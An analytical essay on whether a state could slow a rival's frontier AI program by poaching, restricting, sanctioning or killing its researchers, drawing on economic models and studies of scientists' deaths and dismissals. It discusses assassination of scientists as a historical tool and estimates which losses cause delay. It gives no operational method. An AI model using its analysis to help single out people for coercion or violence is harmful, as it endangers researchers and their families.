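# Targeting a rival's AI researchers to slow its program

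## How a state can target a rival's researchers

A state that wants to lead in artificial intelligence can try to slow a rival by targeting its researchers. It can hire them away, restrict their travel, prosecute or sanction them, persuade them to defect, or kill them. Governments have tried all of these methods on weapons scientists since the 1940s. It is less clear whether they would work against a frontier AI program (a company or state effort to build the most capable AI models), or whether the state using them would end up better off.

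### Why delay a rival

The usual argument is that a lead in AI may compound. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so the leading program could pull further ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the possibility that a small American lead would grow into a much larger one. Some writers think this could end in a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that one state could get its way in every domain of power indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress suddenly speeds up. In that case, a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. If that is right, delaying a rival by even a few months at the right moment would be a large advantage.

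*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sceptical about the military value of a lead in AI. It argues that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, in which case a lead in AI would have to be very big to matter, and a lead that big is hard to get. The paper also forecasts sabotage or even missile strikes by states that fear falling behind. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney examines a similar forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that countries will attack a rival's data centers to stop it from building superintelligence first. So the state trying to slow its rival could just as well be the one that is behind.

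For a sense of scale, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from one of the leading American AI companies, put American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones in May 2026. It argued that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models could stretch this to 12 to 24 months. (Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it has a stake in the controls it asks for.)

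### Why people, and not only chips

*Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (Frazier, 2025) lists five inputs to AI progress: compute (the computing power used to train and run models and test ideas), data, algorithms, energy and talent. A state can target most of these. It can refuse to sell chips, attack data centers, or steal model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists compute, weights and algorithmic secrets as what a leading state would have to secure, and notes that the secrets already cross borders easily. Frazier objects that the United States guards the other four inputs but leaves its experts exposed.

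Unlike chips, researchers can change sides and take their knowledge with them, and a state can frighten them or pressure them through their relatives. *On the rationality of deterring ASI* points out that many researchers at American labs have backgrounds and family in rival nations.

How much talent matters relative to compute is disputed. Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (2025) that managing AI talent will be far more consequential than tracking chips. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view, that Chinese labs already have world-class researchers and are held back by a lack of compute. On this account, better algorithms don't get around the shortage, because finding them takes experiments that need compute. If Anthropic is right, a state that lures away a Chinese lab's researchers is targeting an input the lab has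 in good supply. One could reply that a lab short of chips depends more than others on people who know how to get the most out of them. Neither argument is backed by a measurement of how much losing a researcher slows a lab.

### Five instruments

The mildest method is poaching, or hiring people away from a rival by offering pay, computing power or freedom. Companies routinely do this to each other. Frazier repeats a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that Meta offered many OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Governments can also offer things that companies can't, such as the visa for scientists and the research grants that China now uses to court foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

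Induced defection also needs the researcher's agreement. A defector leaves one state's program for another's, usually in secret and with the second state's help, as the CIA hoped Iran's nuclear scientists would do. Defection is riskier than being poached, and relatives share the risk, so Rehman wants the United States to offer family reunification to a small number of prominent foreign AI scientists.

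A state can use visa and travel limits without a researcher's consent, either to keep a rival's students and scientists out or to make it hard for them to go home. Frazier gives a hypothetical example of the second use. About a quarter of the roughly 200 researchers behind the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent time at American institutions, and Frazier reasons that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by impeding the return of those 50 people. Frazier doesn't endorse the tactic, and the reasoning is incomplete because it assumes that the other 150 could not have done their work.

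Prosecution, sanctions and work bans all rely on the threat of punishment. A work ban bars a state's own citizens or residents from working for a rival's program. The United States has had something close to one since 2021, when it put export controls on Americans who do business with military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and some other countries. In August 2026, lawmakers from both parties asked the administration to cover civilian intelligence agencies as well, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek China intelligence work ban* (2026). Rehman would go further and ban US citizens from working for any Chinese AI company.

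Finally, a state can kill researchers, as Israel has done to nuclear scientists in Iran. Frazier cites a count by Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark of more than 100 nuclear scientists "targeted" since 1944. That count includes scientists whom states captured, threatened or injured, not only those they killed.

One way to rank these methods is by how coercive they are. Another is by whether the acting state or the targeted state controls the outcome.

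| Instrument | The researcher's part | Who controls the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poaching | Agrees freely | Mostly the target state, which can match the offer or close the border |
| Induced defection | Agrees, at great personal risk | Mostly the target state, which can watch its scientists and hold their families |
| Visa and travel limits | Has no say | The acting state at its own border; the target state decides what to offer people who are turned away |
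| Prosecution, sanctions and work bans | Obeys or faces punishment | The acting state, but only over people within reach of its law and banks |
| Killing | Has no say | The acting state if it can reach the person; the target state decides on protection and on a successor |

The two rankings roughly match. Gentler measures tend to be easier for the target state to block, which is awkward for the acting state. Exit controls, which require a state's own people to get permission to go abroad, can stop both poaching and defection. China recently gave its authorities the power to stop engineers and specialists from leaving (Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*).

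### Four effects that people often run together

Removing a researcher deprives the program of that person's work until someone else takes it over. This is one of four effects, and the one most people have in mind.

A measure can also frighten those who stay. Frazier imagines an attack on a handful of AI experts in California and suggests that others would hesitate to go to work, some would leave the field, and a few might move to a country that protected them better. A measure can frighten far more people than it directly affects, so fear could easily be the larger effect. It is also harder to predict, because frightened scientists might quit or might move to a guarded site and carry on.

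The acting state can also learn from the researchers it targets. This needn't slow the rival, since the colleagues left behind keep their own knowledge. Operation Paperclip, in which the United States brought over more than 1,600 German specialists at the end of the Second World War, is close to a pure case of learning without slowing a rival. Rehman credits the specialists with a leading part in American rocketry and space technology, but Germany was beaten and had no program left to delay. Killing is the opposite extreme, because both sides lose whatever the scientist knew.

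Finally, a measure can deter new recruits. A student who sees researchers prosecuted or killed may choose another subject. The effect would take years to appear, and it might matter little if AI progress stays as fast as it is now.

Visa limits seem to affect mostly recruits and the flow of knowledge, and hardly affect senior people, so a state that used them to remove a rival's best people would mostly fail. An analyst at the Singapore school RSIS, in a CNA article excerpted as *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expected elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers moved less.

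### What the researchers do

How much a program loses when it loses a researcher depends on that person's work. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), though old for the field, lists in unusual detail who did what. For pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, it has separate headings for enlarging the computer cluster, preparing data, designing the model and its optimization, building the software that spreads training over many chips, and checking that the hardware computes correctly. Another heading, "training run babysitting", lists 24 people who monitored the run itself, in which a fault can waste a lot of expensive computing.

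Everyone listed under the headings for training software and hardware correctness was also among the 24 babysitters. This may have made the project fragile, since it depended on a couple of dozen people. It could equally have protected the project against losing any one of them, since 23 others had seen the same run.

Before a large training run, researchers decide what should go into it using ablations, small experiments that change one thing at a time. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models, stresses that intuition about these choices is often wrong. For example, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though it sounds like an obvious way to make them smarter. No team can test everything, so much of the skill lies in choosing which experiments are worth running, an ability people in the field call research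 taste.

Much of this work leaves a written record, so newcomers can start from existing code, model designs and training settings. The Chinese model Kimi K2 started from the published design of DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3, which was at the frontier in 2024. This is a serious objection to the idea that programs depend on a few irreplaceable people, at least for published methods. The objection is weaker at the frontier, where companies keep their methods secret.

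The record leaves out tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by doing the work and that written instructions do not fully convey. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, who is quoted in *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) as saying that "we can know more than we can tell". Hugging Face gives an example from its own model, SmolLM3. A bug had stripped every training example of the instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave. The test scores looked fine, and they didn't change when the team fixed the bug. The team found it only by trying out the model in different personas, such as a pirate, and noticing that it ignored them. Hugging Face then wrote the lesson down as a rule (always try the model yourself, even if the scores are good). Tacit knowledge can therefore become written knowledge, but a beginner who reads this rule still won't know which oddities are worth a day's investigation.

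The guide calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and says that teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than those that train one a year. Employers also seem to value this experience. In a job advertisement for a training researcher, OpenAI looks for people who have already contributed to major training runs, which few places in the world can offer.

The damage from losing a researcher also depends on whether tacit knowledge is held by individuals or by groups. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge that small, closed circles of experts have developed in conversation. If AI research is like this, losing one member does limited damage because the circle still has the knowledge, and whoever hires that member gets only part of it. Losing most of a team at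 once would be much worse. Language models may help reduce even that damage, since *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that they can extract tacit knowledge from experts' decisions and help pass it to novices.

### How long the delay is, and who pays

Replacement time is how long a program takes to restore the work that a lost person did. Delay is how much later the program reaches a given result than it would have otherwise. The two can be very different. Suppose a researcher needs three more months to prepare a training run, leaves today, and takes five months to replace. If the data center for the run opens in eight months, the successor finishes just in time and there is no delay. If the data center is ready now, the delay is the full five months. The delay can also be longer than the replacement time if the successor misses a fault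 that the original researcher would have caught and the run has to start again. Fame is a poor guide to who the key researchers are, meaning those whose loss would noticeably slow a program until a replacement could do the job as well.

In December 1944 the United States sent an agent, Moe Berg, to a lecture in Zurich with orders to shoot the physicist Werner Heisenberg if he said anything to suggest that the German atomic bomb was succeeding. Berg heard nothing to suggest this and did not shoot him. As Rehman recounts, the Allies later found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Killing Heisenberg, Germany's best-known physicist, would have caused no delay that mattered to the war.

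The evidence has to show how long the measure delays the rival's program, since a few weeks would mean little against a lead of a year or two, and what harm it does to the state that uses it. The standard warning is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech whom American officials falsely accused of espionage and expelled in 1955. Qian went on to found China's ballistic missile and space programs. Something similar may have happened more recently with Russia. According to Rehman, over 100,000 information technology specialists left after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but most could not get American or European visas and settled in nearby countries, and Russia has since been good at coaxing its specialists back.

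The United States has more to lose than most countries from measures that scare a rival's researchers. According to Rehman, about 69 percent of Silicon Valley's technology workforce is foreign-born and 16 percent is from China, so an American measure that scares Chinese researchers in general also scares many who already work for American companies.

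## Theory: when losing a few people slows a whole program

Suppose a frontier AI program has 200 researchers and loses ten. Depending on which simple model of research we use, the program either falls behind by about a week per year, falls behind by a month and a half per year, or stops until someone else can do the missing work. The models differ in their assumptions about whether researchers are interchangeable and whether the others can carry on without a particular person.

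### Labour and compute

The simplest model treats research as a mix of two ingredients:

R = L^a × K^(1−a)

R is the speed of research, L is effective research labour (researchers weighted by how much each contributes, plus any work that AI does), and K is compute. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much labour matters. If a is 0.4, losing 1 percent of a program's labour slows its research by about 0.4 percent, provided its compute stays the same.

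A lab's budget gives a rough estimate of *a*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a lab that wants the most research for its money hires people until another dollar spent on researchers brings as much progress as another dollar spent on chips. At that point, *a* equals labour's share of research spending. If the lab gets the balance wrong, the share still shows what the lab believes about *a*.

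Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, staff accounted for about 25 percent of combined spending on staff and research compute in 2025 at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. For Anthropic the share was at most 41 percent, because the available figure includes other costs. Not all staff are researchers, so researchers' shares are probably lower still. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an a of 0.7, but that comes from American research and development as a whole, most of which needs far less compute than AI research. An a of 0.4 is therefore more likely to overstate the importance of researchers than to understate it.

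The table gives illustrative numbers for some losses from the program of 200, assuming that a is 0.4, compute stays the same and nobody replaces the lost people within the year.

| Loss | Fall in research speed | Delay after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten average researchers (5% of L) | 2% | About a week |
| Twenty average researchers (10% of L) | 4% | Half a month |
| Ten researchers who supply 30% of L | 13% | 1.6 months |

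The delay stops growing once the replacements work as well as the people who left. If that takes six months, the delay in the last row falls from 1.6 months to 0.8.

### When talent is very uneven

In the last row, each of the ten contributes about as much as eight of their colleagues. Outsiders can't easily tell whether real programs are that uneven, because published headcounts combine all staff. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to release staff numbers by seniority, which would partly fill this gap.

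The formula may also understate the value of researchers whose main skill is research taste, because they help a lab learn more from the same compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) includes a term for how well a lab can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, the compute for one full-scale experiment is enough for a thousand useful small ones. A lab that loses the person who is best at this loses some effective compute as well as some labour. If effective compute falls by a tenth, research slows by 6 percent, more than it would from losing twenty average researchers.

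The effect of losing people also depends on how easily compute can replace them. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution between the two at 1, a middling value. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from the staff numbers, pay and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two contradictory results. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, meaning that compute replaces people fairly easily. When they instead counted how many near-frontier experiments a lab could run, it was about zero, meaning that a lab needs people and experiments in fixed proportions.

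It's hard to put much weight on either number. Whitfill and Wu had 27 data points, and they had to assume that the ratio of research compute to training compute was the same in every company and year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises a more general problem. Research labour and compute grew together, so it's hard to tell which of them caused past progress.

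An elasticity of substitution of 2.58 makes little difference to a program that loses 30 percent of its researchers, since research slows by 12.5 percent instead of 13. It matters much more if researchers and chips are needed in fixed proportions. The program then slows by the full 30 percent if researchers are the scarce input. It may not slow at all if it already has more researchers than its chips can keep busy, which is roughly how Anthropic describes the Chinese labs.

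### When one weak step spoils the whole

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name of his model from the space shuttle Challenger. It had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In the O-ring model, output comes from multiplying the quality of every step. Leaving out capital, the formula is:

Y = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

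Here n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake, and each q is the share of its value that the product keeps when one worker performs one task.

Small differences in skill have large effects in this model. With twenty tasks, the product keeps 82 percent of its full value if q is 0.99 for each task, but only 36 percent if q is 0.95. If a team of twenty people at 0.99 has to replace one of them with a stand-in at 0.5, its output roughly halves, however good the other nineteen are. Putting two stand-ins in the same job wouldn't help, because Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality.

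If nobody can do a task, its q is zero and so is the output. Losing the only person with a necessary skill therefore delays the program by the full time it takes to replace them, even if the other 199 researchers remain and however much compute it has.

Taken literally, the O-ring model would make every program implausibly fragile, since people fall ill and change jobs all the time. Labs cope by having several people who can do each necessary job, as OpenAI did with the 24 people who watched over GPT-4's training. If a second person is just as good, losing the first causes almost no delay. The model therefore predicts either hardly any delay or a very long one, depending on whether the lab has such a substitute, which outsiders can rarely see.

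*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an intermediate version, in which research consists of many tasks that complement each other, so neglecting one holds back the others without reducing total output to zero. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why some countries are so much richer than others, shows that weak links matter most where inputs complement each other, while the best performers matter most where one input can easily replace another.

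AI research probably contains both kinds of work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12 percent of Z.ai's and 23 percent of MiniMax's. Most of the rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A failed experiment usually wastes only the labour and compute spent on it, so the labour and compute formula suits this exploratory work fairly well. The final run looks more like Kremer's chain of tasks, because every released model depends on it even though it takes a small share of the compute.

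### Why hiring someone differs from removing them

Poaching moves labour from one program to another. Suppose the ten researchers who supply 30 percent of their program's labour join a rival of the same size and are as productive there. Their old program slows by 13 percent, and the new one speeds up by 11 percent. After a year, the old program is 1.6 months behind where it would have been, and the new one is 1.3 months ahead. The resulting gap between the programs is almost twice as large as if the ten had left without joining the rival.

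The recruiter gains much less if its own program is already large. A program with five times as much labour would speed up by only about 2 percent, or roughly a week per year. The gain is also small if the recruiter lacks enough compute for the new researchers, or if they did well mainly because of their former colleagues. In the O-ring model, a recruiter that already has someone for the task gains nothing.

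A recruiter can also gain a lot while the old employer loses hardly anything. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in an intelligence journal, Dennis describes how laboratories in the 1930s struggled to build cyclotrons, an early kind of particle accelerator, from published papers. The physicist Merle Tuve got around the problem by bringing a graduate of the original Berkeley group to Washington. Berkeley still had the machine's inventor and his other students.

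### Whether a program can forget how to do something

In the O-ring model, losing a person does the most damage when the program can't recover their skill from documents. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons depend on such skills, in a 1995 article reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They thought the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb. If designers died without training successors, their tacit knowledge would be lost. The physics textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original work.

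One piece of evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated how many people the job would take. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Planners first sketched a laboratory for a few dozen scientists and assistants, but less than three years later Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000.

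MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed later American designers. These designers used simulation programs with as many as a million lines of code, but still considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25 percent of the measured yield. Experienced designers used their judgment where the programs fell short. One tried to put that judgment into a classified textbook and couldn't. A newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s.

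Attempts to copy nuclear weapons work have been difficult even with written information. America's second weapons laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's written records, and its first two tests were embarrassing failures. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build its own, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

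This evidence is weaker than it looks. Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union had to build a whole atomic industry as well as a bomb. Britain took longer than the Americans had even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, which fits the argument poorly. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that other countries' first tests all seem to have worked. They also note that some of the designers gave their testimony as part of a fight against a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress how much they relied on experience. In a newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Dennis seems right to conclude, more modestly, that a program without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but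 probably still succeeds.

The argument is also about losing nearly everyone, since weapons designers reviewed each other's work and trained their juniors face to face. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, goes further, arguing that a lasting loss requires dismantling a whole system of people, materials and institutions. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, argues that attacks on individuals may slow the work for a while but can't erase what the victims have already taught others.

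### How far the argument carries over to AI

AI programs retain more knowledge than weapons programs do when they lose researchers. Code and papers record much of the work, and model weights are more useful than a blueprint because anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without knowing how it was trained. So a lab that loses researchers keeps its existing models but risks slower progress on the next one.

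AI researchers can also rebuild lost skills faster than nuclear weapons designers could. Nuclear tests were expensive and politically sensitive, so designers had few chances to learn from them. An AI researcher can run a small experiment, see what went wrong and try again, often within days. Training a replacement surely takes far less than ten years, although nobody seems to have measured how long.

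Know-how also spreads between companies, most obviously when staff change jobs. Denain and Wu add that followers can pick up ideas from publications and rumours, train on a leading model's output or study its behaviour. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. If these channels work well, followers should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is thin.

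Some tacit knowledge eventually gets built into equipment. When PCR, a method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Dennis points out that laboratories now buy a machine. Training older kinds of AI model also seems to be getting less dependent on such people, as Hugging Face's estimate for Llama 3 suggests.

Large training runs at the frontier are the main exception. They cost too much to repeat for practice, and companies keep the details secret. A written record can list the faults of the last run, but the next one may use a new cluster and a different design and go wrong in new ways. These runs resemble weapons design more than any other part of AI work does, and losing most of an experienced team could plausibly cause a delay of months.

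### What would tell the models apart

If researchers are roughly interchangeable, the number who leave should matter much more than who they are. If talent is very uneven, losing ten obscure people should slow the program much less than losing the ten best. If Kremer's model is closest to the truth, most departures should have no visible effect, but a few should completely stop some piece of work.

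Another test would be whether extra compute can make up for the lost people. In the labour and compute formula, a program that loses 30 percent of its labour can restore its old speed with about 27 percent more compute. That is a small increase compared with the growth in the industry's total stock of AI chips, which is about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, though the program would presumably have bought more chips anyway. But more chips won't help if the program has lost the only person with a necessary skill.

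Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be informative but expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If a is 0.4, the answers should be about 32 percent, 52 percent and 100 percent. If managers say that doubling only one would achieve almost nothing, the program needs people and compute in closer to fixed proportions. Finding out whether it depends on particular people would take a separate question.

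High pay for famous researchers fits a world in which a few people do much of the work, but it also fits Kremer's O-ring model, in which wages rise steeply with skill. His model differs in that the best workers end up together, so a secretary at a top law firm earns more than one at a local firm. Unusually good pay for everyone at the leading AI labs, including support staff, would therefore be some evidence for the O-ring model, although rich companies may simply be sharing their profits.

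Ordinary resignations are poor evidence for any of these models, because people often leave when a project is already in trouble. Sudden deaths are much better evidence, because they are rarely related to how the work was going.

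## Natural experiments: scientists who died or were dismissed

A scientist's sudden death is a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that helps them separate cause from coincidence. If a scientist dies of a heart attack and their colleagues then publish less than similar people whose colleague lived, the death is probably the reason. Economists have studied several thousand deaths of scientists and inventors this way, as well as the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish academics. These studies measure papers, patents and wages and don't measure delay directly, but they are still the best evidence on how much a research group loses when it loses one person.

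### What collaborators lose

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang identified 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, by their grants, citations, patents and honours. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of them died suddenly, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. They left 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, an average of 47 each. The economists matched nearly every one of these coauthors to a scientist with a similar career whose own eminent coauthor was still alive.

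After the star died, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent, with papers in frequently cited journals counting for more. The fall became statistically significant only after three or four years, and output never recovered. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the coauthors took a while to use up the star's last ideas, and that many felt the loss only when they next applied for a grant.

Most coauthors had no joint project for the star's death to disrupt, since the average pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last of them nine years earlier. Close and recent collaborators did slightly worse than the others, but the difference could be chance. The stars' connections don't seem to have been the main reason for the losses either, because coauthors of stars with ties to grant panels did no worse than the rest. Output fell most among coauthors who worked on topics similar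 to the star's, and among those whose star was especially well cited. The economists conclude that a small circle of specialists had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

If 47 coauthors each lose 5 to 8 percent of their output, the combined loss equals the work of two to four average coauthors, on top of the star's own work. Suppose a program of 200 loses a star who is worth eight average researchers, and 47 colleagues each become 8 percent less productive. With *a* at 0.4 in the labour and compute formula, research slows by about 2.4 percent, or nine days a year, which is noticeable but hardly decisive. One reason to distrust the figure is that the study covers only other faculty members, leaving out the students and junior researchers in the star's own laboratory, who are probably the closest equivalent to a team at an AI company.

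Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, looked more closely at which collaborators suffer. They studied 9,263 pairs, each made up of a coauthor and one of 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008. For each pair they calculated a "cognitive distance" between 0 and 1. Two scientists are close if they published in journals that are close to each other, and two journals are close if they cite the same journals in similar proportions.

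Si and Wang expected a survivor's loss to depend on this distance, d, as follows:

L(d) = w₁(1 − d)^α + w₂d^β

The first term represents ideas that pass between people who share a specialty, and it shrinks as distance grows. The second represents skills that the survivor lacks and the dead partner supplied, and it grows with distance. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each term matters, and α and β, both above 1, set how steeply each changes. The loss falls with distance if shared ideas matter far more, but is U-shaped if both terms matter, with the smallest loss at an intermediate distance.

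Si and Wang found that high-quality output fell significantly only among close partners, while the number of papers fell among both close and distant partners and held up best among those in between. The result for distant partners is less certain. When Si and Wang looked at them separately, one estimate showed them publishing more after the death, although this increase disappeared under a method better suited to counting papers. If the pattern is real, a program that lost the leading mind in a specialty would see the quality of the other specialists' work suffer, while losing the one person with an unusual skill would reduce the amount of work done.

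### When outsiders take over

Collaborators write only a small part of what a field publishes, so Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined how a star scientist's death affects the rest. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and some after a long illness. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm found the articles most similar in content, whoever wrote them. The economists treated each set as a small subfield and compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose star was still alive, leaving out the stars' own papers.

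The star's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Because collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, the increase from everyone else fully offset their decline within five years. Overall output rose by about 5 percent, though that could be chance. Non-collaborators also published about 38 percent more papers that ended up among the most cited 1 percent.

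Most of the newcomers came from other fields and did not build on the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star who was still alive. They were slower to enter the field where the star's collaborators formed a tight group or had influence over funding and publication.

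The 20.7 percent fall is much bigger than the 5 to 8 percent fall in coauthors' total output in the earlier study. The samples differ, but the most likely explanation is that many collaborators moved to other subjects and kept working.

A state that killed a leading scientist could therefore speed up the field it wanted to slow. The economists warn against applying their results to "big science" such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work. Azoulay told Inside Higher Ed that the results might extend to other sciences that need few resources, but were no argument for getting rid of senior scientists. Frontier AI needs enormous resources, so a better idea alone isn't enough for an outsider to enter the field.

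### Dismissals and bombs

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants who had a Jewish grandparent or whose politics it distrusted. Most German professors were civil servants. The dismissals spread to Austria's universities in 1938, after Germany annexed the country. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012) compares the effect of losing the dismissed scientists with the effect of losing buildings to Allied bombs between 1942 and 1945. Its data cover scientists in German and Austrian departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at seven dates between 1926 and 1980.

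The regime chose its victims by ancestry and politics, but it removed many of the country's best scientists, including 11 past or future Nobel laureates.

| Subject | Share of scientists the regime dismissed, 1933–1940 | Their share of citations to papers from before 1933 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | 15.0% | 64.0% |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 61.3% |

The losses varied widely between departments, which makes the comparison possible. Heidelberg lost 60 percent of its mathematicians and almost 10 percent of its chemists, but none of its physicists. The bombs likewise destroyed some departments and missed others.

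Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, a unit based on how much departments typically differ, while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered it by only 0.05. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961 and may have been slightly ahead by 1970, perhaps because their new facilities were better, but departments that had lost people were still behind in 1980. These results held up when Waldinger left out East Germany and Austria and accounted for bomb damage to the rest of the city.

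Waldinger estimates that by 1980 the dismissals had reduced the affected departments' output in top journals by 9,576 papers, or a third. Bombing reduced output by 1,028 papers, or about 6 percent. The dismissed scientists accounted for only 1,181 papers, so most of the loss from the dismissals must have come about in some other way.

Much of the decline in departments' output came from hiring. Departments that lost scientists shrank, but this explains only part of the decline. They also appointed weaker people for decades, especially if they had lost someone outstanding. Losing a scientist from the top 5 percent lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for losing a scientist of any quality. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016), the published version of the study, explains that outstanding scientists matter so much because they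 attract other successful scientists.

*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) examines the same dismissals by following individual scientists at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who stayed in badly hit departments did not become less productive than those in departments that had lost nobody. The published version (Waldinger, 2012) reports that this was true even when the lost colleagues had been very good. But losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, provided the two had published together within the previous four years.

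The results fit together because a department's output is the sum of what its members produce. A department of ten professors who each publish two papers a year produces 20 papers. If the government dismisses three of them and the university eventually replaces them with people who publish one paper each, the department produces 17, even though the seven who stayed are as productive as before. The scientists who lost a coauthor often worked at other universities, so their losses don't show up in comparisons of departments. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* adds that department quality did matter for PhD students, who had no network elsewhere yet. This may have added to the long decline.

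The figure of 9,576 papers probably overstates Germany's national loss, which is the loss that matters to a state targeting a rival, because it comes from comparing departments that lost people with departments that did not. If a good chemist avoided a damaged department and went to an intact one, the gap between the two widened, but the country still had the chemist. Waldinger also cites quantitative research showing that the dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift of scientific leadership to the United States.

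### Inventors and small firms

Company research is closer to AI work than university research is. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) uses American patent and tax records to compare the co-inventors of 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger with the co-inventors of similar inventors who lived. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors of those who died earned 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15 percent.

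Most of the inventors who died were not stars, having applied for two or three patents on average. Their partners still lost more than the partners of the star life scientists had, mainly because of joint work that never happened. In the years after the death, the survivors' total patents fell by about 9 percent, but their patents without the dead partner fell by only about 3 percent. The loss was larger for pairs who had worked together a lot. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners gradually learn how to work with each other, and that a survivor can't quickly rebuild this with someone new.

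The deaths did not hurt colleagues who had never patented with the dead inventor. In firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, these colleagues were slightly more likely to have a job afterwards and produced slightly more patents, perhaps because they got the promotion or budget that the dead inventor would have had. The lack of harm agrees with Waldinger's finding about the professors who stayed. Jaravel and colleagues cite Borjas and Doran's 2015 paper on another natural experiment, the emigration of Soviet mathematicians, as further evidence that losing direct collaborators matters.

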